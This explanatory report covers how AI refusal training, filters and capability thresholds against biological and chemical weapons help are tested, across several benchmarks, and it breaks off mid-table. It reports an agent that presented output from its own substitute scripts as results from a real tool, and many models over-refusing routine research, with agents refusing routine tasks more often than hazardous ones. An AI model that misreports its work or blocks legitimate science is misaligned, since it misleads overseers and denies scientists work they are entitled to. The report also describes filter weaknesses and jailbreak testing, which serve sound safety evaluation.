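# Can AI agents be steered to help with biological or chemical weapons? How refusal training is tested, and what the tests show

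## What is being tested: models, agents and the safeguards around them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to respond to questions and requests. The worry is that a model that knows biology or chemistry well could supply some of the expertise an attacker lacks. The companies that make the best-known models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), train them to refuse to help with biological and chemical weapons. They also run filters around the models, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and give some kinds of answers only to users they have vetted.

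These protections were originally developed for conversations in which a person types a question and a model types an answer. The same companies now also sell agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can take actions as well as write text. A model that refuses a request in conversation may not refuse it when working as an agent halfway through a long task, and testing only conversations can't show whether it will.

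### One task done two ways

Suppose someone wants to know whether spring now comes earlier to their town than it did thirty years ago. If they ask a chat model, it explains where the weather service keeps its temperature records, proposes a definition of "spring" that a computer can work with, and writes a short program to do the counting. The person then downloads the records and runs the program. When it stops at a missing value, they paste the error message back into the chat and try again with the corrected version. An agent given the same one-sentence request downloads the records, runs the program and corrects the errors itself, and delivers a chart some minutes later.

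The same model can be used on its own or as an agent. A harness turns it into an agent by giving it tools, files and instructions. When the model writes a command, this software runs it and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the ChatGPT agent released in July 2025 had a web browser, a terminal for running code with restricted network access, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive.

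A chat model can do harm only through what it writes to the user, so a tester can judge it by reading its answer. An agent might fetch or compute something it should not and still end with a harmless message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes tests that score the model's actions as well as its final reply.

A change to the harness can also change a result even if the model stays the same, so an agent's score applies only to the model, harness and date tested. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, encountered this when it assessed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Partway through the assessment, the product apparently changed. The agent began to answer after a single step of about fifteen seconds, rather than working through long chains of searches and code, and its scores on the questions being tested at the time fell below those of o3, an earlier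 OpenAI model.

### Three questions inside "steered to help"

The claim that someone steered an agent to help with a weapon combines three questions: whether the system complied, whether its help was correct, and whether that help would matter to someone attempting harm. In public debate, people often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Between refusing a request and giving full instructions, a model can answer in general terms, as an encyclopaedia would. OpenAI counts both refusals and safely general answers as passes on its biological safety tests. A score of 0.95 on such a test therefore means that 95 responses in 100 contained nothing that the company's policy forbids, though the model may have refused fewer than 95 times.

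A model can comply with a request and still get the answer wrong. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent with its usual safeguards removed, which lets testers measure what the system can do. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, but found incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. In a separate exercise, SecureBio asked the agent to use biological design software. When the agent failed to install or run it, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results, which would have counted as help on a benchmark that measured only willingness.

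Even correct help may make no difference. The user may have been able to find the same facts in a library, or may lack the practical skills, premises or materials to use them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Trials with human volunteers can measure uplift on harmless stand-in tasks, but nobody can ethically run such a trial with an actual weapon.

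Serious harm requires a yes to all three questions. Answering a forbidden question therefore does not show that a model is dangerous, since the answer may be false or freely available. Likewise, a high score from a variant with its safeguards off does not show what a member of the public could get out of the product. In tests of agents, tools can affect correctness as well as compliance, because an agent that can look things up and run its own code has a chance to catch its own errors. A rise in useful output after someone adds tools does not necessarily mean that the model has become more likely to comply.

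### The layers of protection, from the model outwards

Refusal training changes how the model itself responds. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request for help with weaponisation, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which are useful both for legitimate science and for causing harm. The model responds based on the conversation so far, any files, and whatever its tools return. It usually has no information about who is asking or what the same person asked in earlier conversations. To withhold help, it can only decline, answer in general terms, or leave a tool unused. A model refusal is one that the model produces in its own answer.

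OpenAI tested this layer separately from the others. On hard prompts from testers who had doctorates relevant to biosafety, ChatGPT agent responded safely in 0.879 of cases, against 0.779 for o4-mini, an earlier model. In the remaining eighth or so, only the outer layers could have kept an unsafe answer from reaching the user. The later GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 on OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, but those are a different set, so the two models' scores do not show a trend.

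A filter is a separate program that the provider runs on inputs and outputs, and it can impose a provider block whatever the model has written. OpenAI built the filter for ChatGPT agent in two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which category of biological threat the text falls into, if any, and this determines whether the user may see it. The filter scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final output. In the weather example, it would have scanned the opening request, each visit to the weather service's site, and the finished chart's caption.

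Recall is the share of dangerous items that such a filter catches, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, so it missed about one dangerous item in six, and about a third of the items it flagged were harmless. The company says it chose this balance knowingly, preferring to catch more dangerous items even if that sometimes stops harmless work.

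A model's refusal and a block by the provider's filter can look much the same to a user, because neither gives an answer. An experimenter who counts them together will overstate how often the model itself refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates them by covering the same model with its biology filters off, with no safeguards, and with the full public safeguards.

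How much protection two layers give together depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Let *p* be the fraction of hard requests that gets past the model and *q* the fraction that gets past the filter. If the failures are independent, the fraction that gets past both is *p* × *q*. If requests that get past the model also tend to get past the filter, the fraction can be as large as the smaller of *p* and *q*. With *p* at 0.12 and *q* at 0.16, close to the ChatGPT agent figures, about 2 per cent get past both if the failures are independent, and 12 per cent in the worst case. Those figures come from different test sets, each chosen for its difficulty, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. OpenAI presumably has this effect in mind when it says it trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them.

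Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. Automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats review conversations with ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI can then ban the user, try to stop them returning under another name and, in extreme cases, notify the police. By then the user may already have read the answer. The argument for this approach is that a biological weapon takes time. In OpenAI's analysis of how an attack would unfold, the attacker returns to the model persistently over weeks or months. The company also supposes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single reply that slips past one layer of safeguards. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis. Both the case for monitoring and the tolerance for single failures depend heavily on it, and it looks weaker the more work an agent can do in one session.

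Vetted access screens users before they make any request. Under the trusted access programme that OpenAI described in 2025, approved customers in fields such as biodefence get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but help with weaponisation stays blocked for them too. The company reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. The practice has continued, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model evaluated on medicinal chemistry and genomics, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. OpenAI can also restrict answers further in high-risk situations by switching on a stricter setting in GPT-6 Astra, which widens the range of dual-use requests that get only a safe, general reply.

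Anthropic uses much the same safeguards. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) preserves a plan from October 2024 with four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a safeguard. The real-time classifier revises its score while the model is still writing its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, also lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence, and security against theft of the model itself. Theft matters because a thief could run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards around the model.

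### Why dual-use science blurs the line

All of these layers need some rule about what to stop, and in biology there is no clear one. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same sentence with different intentions, and a filter that checks only the text cannot tell them apart.

Developers instead sort content by how much damage it could do. OpenAI's scheme for ChatGPT agent has a top category of weaponisation help unlikely to have any legitimate use, and a bottom category of general explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work. The middle category, which OpenAI calls high-risk dual-use biology, includes practical help with modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, even when the purpose is a vaccine or a drug. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions from SecureBio, also uses three tiers. It describes the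 present boundary of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line", and proposes that models refuse general users' requests in the narrow top tier, open the middle tier to verified scientists, and answer everything in the bottom tier.

The middle tier is the hardest to handle because it is full of real medicine. A model that answers every request in this tier gives attackers whatever they could use, but one that refuses them all also rejects legitimate requests, an error called over-refusal that affects many working scientists who will never harm anyone. OpenAI's own figures suggest that reducing one error still increases the other, though by less than one might fear. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate of unsafe replies to OpenAI's dual-use test prompts fell from 8.9 to 3.0 per cent, while the rate of wrongly refused harmless prompts rose from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent.

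A refusal rate depends on someone's judgment about which questions a model should refuse. A different judgment would have produced a different rate from the same answers, so two benchmarks can give different results for the same model without either containing a mistake.

### The capability levels that trigger stronger protection

Not every model has every layer of protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published capability levels at which their own rules require stronger protection.

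In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the level that matters most here is "High". A model reaches it if it can give "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The help must be counterfactual, meaning it goes beyond what a person could get with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline predates ChatGPT, a new model can qualify as High without being any better than the one it replaces. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place, along with security controls. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human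 intervention. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in this domain, as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any one of them looking decisive. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra keeps the two levels, which it describes in shorthand as a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a novel one. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which followed in November, are both High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The definitions may soon change, because OpenAI was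 preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic labels its levels CB, for chemical and biological. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain and then deploy existing weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team that could use the model to take a novel weapon from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026.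 The wording here comes from its Claude Opus 5 card of 24 July, published shortly after version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, though it concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold.

High and CB-1 both concern beginners and known weapons, but CB-1, Anthropic's definition, sets no baseline year, requires the weapons to have catastrophic potential, and includes deployment as well as production. The upper levels differ more. CB-2 covers a team of people using a model, whereas one branch of Critical describes something very like an agent with laboratory equipment attached.

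The companies have so far assigned High and CB-1 as precautions, not as findings that a model can help a beginner build a weapon. Each was uncertain whether its model could, and wanted safeguards in place in case it did. A High rating is rather weak evidence about chemical weapons in particular, because OpenAI uses biological evaluations as the indicator for the whole category. It puts those evaluations first because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

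### The kinds of evidence

Marshall and colleagues distinguish tests of a model's knowledge, tests of its abilities, tests of its refusals, and studies of its effect on what people achieve. Agents and layered safeguards require several more kinds of evaluation.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks of direct questions | Does the model comply when someone asks outright, and does it also turn away harmless questions? |
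| Research tasks for agents | Does an agent notice a hazard inside ordinary-looking work, and stop? |
| The same request in chat and with tools | Does the setting alone change compliance? |
| Harmful goals split into harmless-looking steps | Can a monitor recognise the goal from its pieces? |
| Assessments before release | Which layer stops a skilled tester, and what is left when the provider switches one off? |
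| Capability tests, often on safeguards-off variants | Is the help correct? |
| Trials with people | Do people get further with the model than without it? |
| Records of actual use | What have people tried, and how did the safeguards respond? |

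## Benchmarks that put direct questions to a model

The simplest way to find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests is to send it some and read the answers. A refusal benchmark does this with a fixed list of questions, so that testers can compare models and repeat the test later. The test costs little to run because the model has no tools and each question is asked with no conversation before it.

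Designers add harmless questions on neighbouring subjects to the dangerous ones, and count any refusal of a harmless question as an error. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get full marks.

### How a refusal benchmark is built

BioTIER, SecureBio's three-tier benchmark, contains 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues say a model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks. Of these, 249 are in the top tier, which concerns catastrophic harm, and 149 are in the dual-use tier below it. They say the model should answer the other 144, which are harmless and cover 24 topics. Ten of those topics are deliberately borderline, so the model has to distinguish general or widely known information about a risky subject from information that could help an attacker.

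The harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so a model that simply refused long, practical questions, regardless of danger, would get a misleadingly good score. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set pose the same protein-design task and differ only in the protein. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses one from an organism that laboratories handle under strict containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model refuses one version and answers another, the protein is the likely reason. The team works at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and worries mainly about refusals that halt legitimate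 research.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. Experts wrote the adversarial prompts to get round models' safeguards. The benchmark covers terrorism, fraud and other crime as well as weapons.

A model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time, so Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt to every model ten times, and Weidener and colleagues sent theirs five times. With 52 models, the BioTIER runs produced more than 280,000 answers, far too many for experts to read. If a provider's system reported that it had blocked a request, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models from different companies voted on whether the answer contained the specific information the user had asked for. An answer that did counted as help, even if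 it was incomplete or surrounded by warnings. A vague answer counted as a refusal.

Most designers keep at least some of their prompts private. A public list could give attackers ideas, and a developer could train a model on it, deliberately or not, which would raise the score without making the model safer. SecureBio releases BioTIER only on request, to developers and to researchers it has vetted, and it withholds a further set of prompts that could be used to detect such training. Weidener and colleagues published their 141 matched prompts but withheld 15 others that are openly harmful requests. Outsiders therefore cannot read the withheld prompts and judge whether a model should refuse them.

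### What BioTIER found

The 52 models came from ten developers, and most of the runs date from the spring of 2026. Individual models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the hazardous prompts. Newer models generally refused more. Google's Gemini models, for example, went from refusing roughly 10 per cent in the 2.5 series to about 50 per cent in the next series. Small models often refused much less than larger ones from the same developer. In Anthropic's case, Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the company reserving its strongest protections for its most capable models.

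Over-refusal was much less common. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the models that refused hazardous prompts most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal score, answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless prompts, and those it refused were mostly on topics close to hazardous ones. Most of the other strict models still answered over 85 per cent, so Marshall and colleagues conclude that safety reduces usefulness, but only to a limited extent.

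An overall score, even one of 95 per cent, can also hide a weakness in one topic. One hazardous topic, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. These models answered up to 83 per cent of the prompts in that topic, and most of the 52 models answered all of them.

A model's rank depends on which models it is compared with. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 64.6 per cent of BioTIER's hazardous prompts and ranked second of the 13 models its developer tested. In SecureBio's own study of 52 models, at least eight scored above 90 per cent.

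### Scores that move after release

On 2 July 2026, some weeks after their first runs, Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models with the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same as before. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while the rates for two other companies' models fell by 15 and 12 points. Scores on harmless prompts hardly changed. In May, all of Gemini's refusals were model refusals. By July, nearly all were provider blocks, so Google had apparently added or tightened a filter, and the underlying model may not have changed.

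SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. According to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7 per cent a week later, while still refusing about 99 per cent of the hazardous ones. Another developer's model refused 88.5 per cent of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80 per cent a month later. Both changes came from provider blocks.

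In July, SecureBio could fairly call over-refusal a minority problem, because even the worst over-refuser among the original 52 models answered three quarters of the harmless prompts. That conclusion was out of date by October, when Opus 5.5, one of the leading models on the market, refused nearly two thirds of the same prompts.

BioTIER counts provider blocks as refusals, so its scores reflect what a customer would encounter on a given day and do not isolate the effect of refusal training. The same is true of RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues recorded 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, and 99.8 per cent of these gave the same kind of reason. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates rather than from the model reasoning about each case.

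### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

In a hypothetical example, model A refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and 60 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, A refuses 77.5 per cent of all requests and B refuses 45 per cent. A ranking by overall refusal rate puts A well ahead, although most of its lead comes from refusing harmless requests.

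Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical testing, corrects for this by subtracting one rate from the other:

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Model A scores 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and model B scores 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. A perfect model would score 1. A model that refuses every request, or none, scores 0 because it doesn't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. A negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones.

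Weidener and colleagues define *J* in this way, and their main version treats the dual-use prompts as the dangerous ones. They also calculate a second version from the 15 prompts that ask openly for harm. Overall refusal rates on the matched prompts ran from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across their 19 models. Five of the models show how the measures diverge:

| Model | All matched prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | *J*, dual-use | *J*, openly harmful |
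|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but barely distinguished dual-use prompts from benign ones. Claude Opus's overall refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points from version 4.6 to 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so nearly all the new refusals were of benign research prompts.

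Whether Gemini's results are good or bad depends on whether a model should refuse dual-use prompts at all. These prompts have a legitimate research purpose. A request to design a protein that binds to a toxin, for instance, could be the start of work on an antidote. Someone who thinks a model should help with such work will see Gemini's 17 per cent as good judgment and prefer the version of *J* that uses openly harmful prompts, on which Gemini does very well. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is a more difficult test, but they concede that a single *J* is ambiguous unless its author states which prompts count as dangerous. Their central claim holds on either version, since Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.7 have the two highest refusal rates and a low *J* on both, though the openly harmful version uses only 15 prompts.

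A more serious objection is that *J* gives the two kinds of error equal weight. SecureBio does not calculate *J*, but a rough estimate is possible from its November figures. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused about 99 per cent of hazardous prompts and 43 per cent of harmless ones, would score 0.56. The model that had slipped to refusing 80 per cent of hazardous prompts, and refused only 1 to 3 per cent of harmless ones, would score nearly 0.8. The model that answers a fifth of the hazardous prompts therefore scores higher than the one that answers about a hundredth of them, and a biosecurity official could reasonably prefer the opposite ranking. One dangerous answer might do far more damage than over-refusal, although over-refusal affects far more people. No formula can settle how to weigh the two, so it is better to publish both rates and let readers apply their own weights.

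### What counts as a refusal

Early benchmarks detected refusals by searching each answer for phrases such as "sorry". As Knight and colleagues point out, a model can apologise in its first paragraph and comply in its second. Graders that read the whole answer avoid counting this as a refusal, but they still have to classify every answer as either refusal or compliance, and many answers fit neither category.

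Weidener and colleagues instead sorted responses into five categories: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (where the model deflects or does a narrower task), direct refusal and no real response. Nine of the 18 frontier models they compared refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly helped with at least a tenth of them. In about a third of these partial answers, the model raised a concern about safety or misuse and then helped anyway. A simple refusal rate would count these answers the same as answers that helped without raising a concern.

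Researchers who sort responses into five categories must still decide which ones count as refusals, and Weidener and colleagues do this inconsistently. In their methods section, they count direct refusals and non-responses, but in their results they count direct and indirect refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31.0 per cent under the first definition and 42.1 per cent under the second.

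*FORTRESS* scores responses by how much help they give. For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains a specific piece of help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. The score is the percentage of questions that most of the three language-model judges answer with yes, so a response that gets a yes on three of six questions scores 50. This captures partial help much better than a two-way choice, but experts have to spend time on every prompt.

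There is fairly good evidence that these automated graders are reliable. BioTIER's three graders agreed on about 96 per cent of answers. On RefusalBench, the three judges each gave a different label to only 257 of 12,684 answers, and almost all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal. But graders can agree and still be wrong, since three models with similar training could make the same mistake. Weidener and colleagues had an expert check only a sample of the answers on which the judges disagreed, which would not catch an error that all three shared.

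Marshall and colleagues state that BioTIER gives only an upper limit on the information a person could get, because its graders do not check whether an answer is correct.

Benchmarks differ in how they score prompts that the provider blocks. BioTIER treats a block as a refusal whether the prompt was hazardous or harmless. Scale AI's current *Fortress* leaderboard gives a blocked adversarial prompt a harm score of zero, the best possible, but does not count a blocked harmless prompt as an over-refusal. A crude filter therefore improves the harm score without worsening the over-refusal score, even when it blocks harmless prompts. Under *Fortress*'s rules, much of the over-refusal that SecureBio found in Opus 5.5 would probably not be counted.

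Scores also depend on the standing instructions placed before each question. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of their prompts, using several neutral-sounding versions of these instructions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. The larger changes exceed most of the differences between models that a benchmark is supposed to detect.

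### Why a knowledge test is not a refusal test

Reports on dangerous capabilities often cite the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Scale AI presents as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A high score means that the model has a good deal of knowledge about these subjects, but it is no evidence that the model would provide it to a user who asked.

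*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, November 2026) tested two small models on the same WMDP questions in two forms. One was the original multiple-choice form. The other had no options, so the models had to answer in their own words, and the researchers asked each question eight or ten times. The models refused almost none of the multiple-choice questions, even those they usually refused when answering in their own words. They chose the right option about as often on those questions as on the rest. The models evidently had the knowledge, and the format determined whether they refused to give it.

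Both models are tiny by current standards, with only about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Whether the leading models behave the same way is an open question. But if models of any size almost never refuse WMDP questions, their scores cannot measure how often they refuse.

WMDP is not a good refusal test even without the answer options, because most of its questions read more like exam questions than requests for help. Without the options, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, refused only about a tenth of the questions. Yet it refused 92.7 per cent of explicitly harmful chemistry requests in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). This gap comes from the kind of question asked rather than any change in the model's willingness to refuse.

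### How little there is on chemistry

The tests above cover biology far more than chemistry. OpenAI uses biological tests as its indicator for both. In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blogger writing as osint4cbrne argues that they are a poor substitute for chemical tests because chemical weapons involve different materials, supply chains and production methods. Public benchmarks do little to make up for this. WMDP has 408 chemistry questions, but they test knowledge, not refusal. Of the 500 adversarial prompts that Scale AI has published, 37 concern chemical weapons and 30 concern biological weapons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemistry among future extensions.

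*FORTRESS* is still a useful general check on safeguards. On its leaderboard, which runs from 0 (safest) to 100 (worst), GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 15.6. These averages include fraud and political violence, so they do not show how either model handles a question about a nerve agent. A later version, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), has 1,235 adversarial tasks and, unlike BioTIER, compares English with Korean, but chemistry is again only part of one of its four domains.

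*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), from a company that is automating chemistry, is the best public test of chemical refusals. It asked 11 models how to make 282 molecules. Fifty were harmless, 50 were chemical-warfare agents, and the rest included explosives, poisons and controlled drugs. The models were generally most cautious about warfare agents and explosives. To count both refusals of harmless requests and answers to controlled ones, the company multiplies the share of harmless requests a model answers by the share of controlled ones it refuses, and takes the square root. The best model scored about 85 per cent. Another refused nearly every controlled target but also about 95 per cent of the harmless ones, and scored 23 per cent.

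This index gives a higher score than *J* to a model that refuses almost everything, which would score about 0.05 on *J* in that last case. It also doesn't count "partial disclosure", where a model gave away relevant chemistry before it refused or a filter cut it off. Wang and colleagues record those answers separately and leave them out of the refusal rate, so a model that often began to help and stopped too late would lose no points on the headline score.

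In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more models but looked mainly at drugs. They asked 22 models for help making, preparing or obtaining 100 compounds that appear in official risk records and 200 comparison compounds. The models explicitly refused 22.1 per cent of the requests about risk compounds and 6.1 per cent of the others. This small gap of 16 points is not a finding about weapons, because medicines and psychoactive substances make up 88.5 per cent of the collection behind the study, and a question about preparing a medicine may be legitimate.

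One result bears on refusals more broadly. In a separate question, the models often mentioned that a compound was legally controlled. They went on to give practical help in 73.2 per cent of cases when they mentioned this and 77.8 per cent when they did not, a difference well within the margin of error. A model can identify a substance as restricted without this having much effect on whether it helps.

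An older benchmark, ChemSafetyBench (2024), has over 30,000 samples on the properties, legality and synthesis of chemicals, but the review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) treats its findings as provisional. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) tested chemical knowledge and refusals separately. All the frontier models it covered beat the human expert baseline of 43.3 per cent on WMDP's chemistry questions, and most complied with openly harmful requests. Developers have since replaced those models, and nobody outside the companies has published a test of current models' refusals on chemical weapons that is nearly as large or as careful as BioTIER.

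### Models that anyone can download

All of this matters less if an attacker can use a different model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without the developer's filters or account monitoring. In the BioTIER study, the refusal rates of these models as a group fell in the lower half of the range, and the strictest of them refused 47.1 per cent of the hazardous prompts. Anyone can also retrain these models, which, as Shao and colleagues note, can weaken their refusal training.

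Marshall and colleagues calculated how many of the hazardous prompts a person could get answered by trying one model after another. The most permissive of the 52 models answered 95.2 per cent by itself, and adding five more raised the total only to 97.5 per cent. The four leading closed models that they had retested in July, which are available only through their developers' services, together answered around 60 per cent.

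SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability. It concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive alternatives are free to download. This may go too far, because safeguards on a closed model still offer protection to the extent that its advice would have been better than a permissive model's. A refusal benchmark cannot measure that difference.

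## Benchmarks that give agents biological research tasks

Scientists typically give an agent a task and the data needed to do it, such as a set of measurements to interpret. The wording of the task may not reveal whether it is dangerous. The agent may have to open and analyse the files before it has any reason to object, and by then it could be halfway through the work. To find out whether and when it stopped, a tester has to read the record of the whole run, including the commands and their results.

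### What a single refusal does to a long job

A mistaken refusal in a chat deprives the user of one answer, but Weidener and colleagues point out that when each step of a job depends on the one before, a refusal at any step ends the job. If a filter wrongly stops a fraction *r* of steps, and its mistakes are independent of one another, an agent finishes a job of *n* steps with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With one mistake in every 100 steps, it would finish about 61 per cent of 50-step jobs. Real mistakes probably cluster in certain subjects, in which case agents would finish more jobs overall than the formula predicts but would rarely finish jobs on those subjects.

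Some blocks do not end the run. *BioSecBench-Function*, a test by Wang, Xu and colleagues of how well agents interpret biological data, describes rare cases in which a provider blocks a single tool call because its input or output looks hazardous. With some providers, including xAI, the agent can still finish the task. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends automatically resetting the context after a refusal and having another Claude model retry the request. This keeps the work going, but the result may come from a different model than the one the user chose.

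In the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes asking several agents to do a piece of routine work, reading up on a laboratory method for preparing patient samples and writing a report. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the other models finished in 3 to 27 minutes. This example comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are.

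### How BioSecBench-Refusal works

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) measured such refusals on a much larger scale. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks and attached data files to most of them. The 61 routine tasks adapt analyses from published research, and each cites a paper in which the task would have been relevant. The other 46, called "Red-Team" tasks, are invented scenarios that look like ordinary research but contain a hazard that becomes clear only through analysis.

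Routine tasks often contain words associated with danger because the original research concerned pathogens or toxins, while the writers kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks. A system that judged requests by wording alone should therefore block more routine tasks than hazardous ones.

The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 pairs of model and harness. All four companies' models ran in a harness called PI, and each Anthropic and OpenAI model also ran in its own company's coding agent. Every pair attempted every task three times, for a total of 5,136 runs. About a tenth of these produced nothing to score. The team counted them as not blocked, so the reported refusal rates may be slightly too low.

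A run counted as accepted if the agent tried to answer, whether or not its answer was correct.

### Agents refused routine work more often than hazardous work

Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every pair refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which would give it a negative Youden's *J*. This gap widened as the task's biosafety level, a grade for how strictly a laboratory must contain the organism, rose from 1 to 3. There were too few level 4 tasks to draw a conclusion. Pairs that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

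Most of the refusals were provider blocks. For GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40 per cent of routine attempts and the model itself refused another 4 per cent, or about 7 per cent of those the filter let through. It is unknown how the model would have responded to the blocked attempts, which may well include the tasks it was most likely to refuse.

Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in *BioSecBench-Function*, which has 111 tasks built from published datasets. They tested 22 pairs of model and harness, again running each pair three times on every task.

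| Provider | Share of attempts refused | Share of refusals that were provider blocks |
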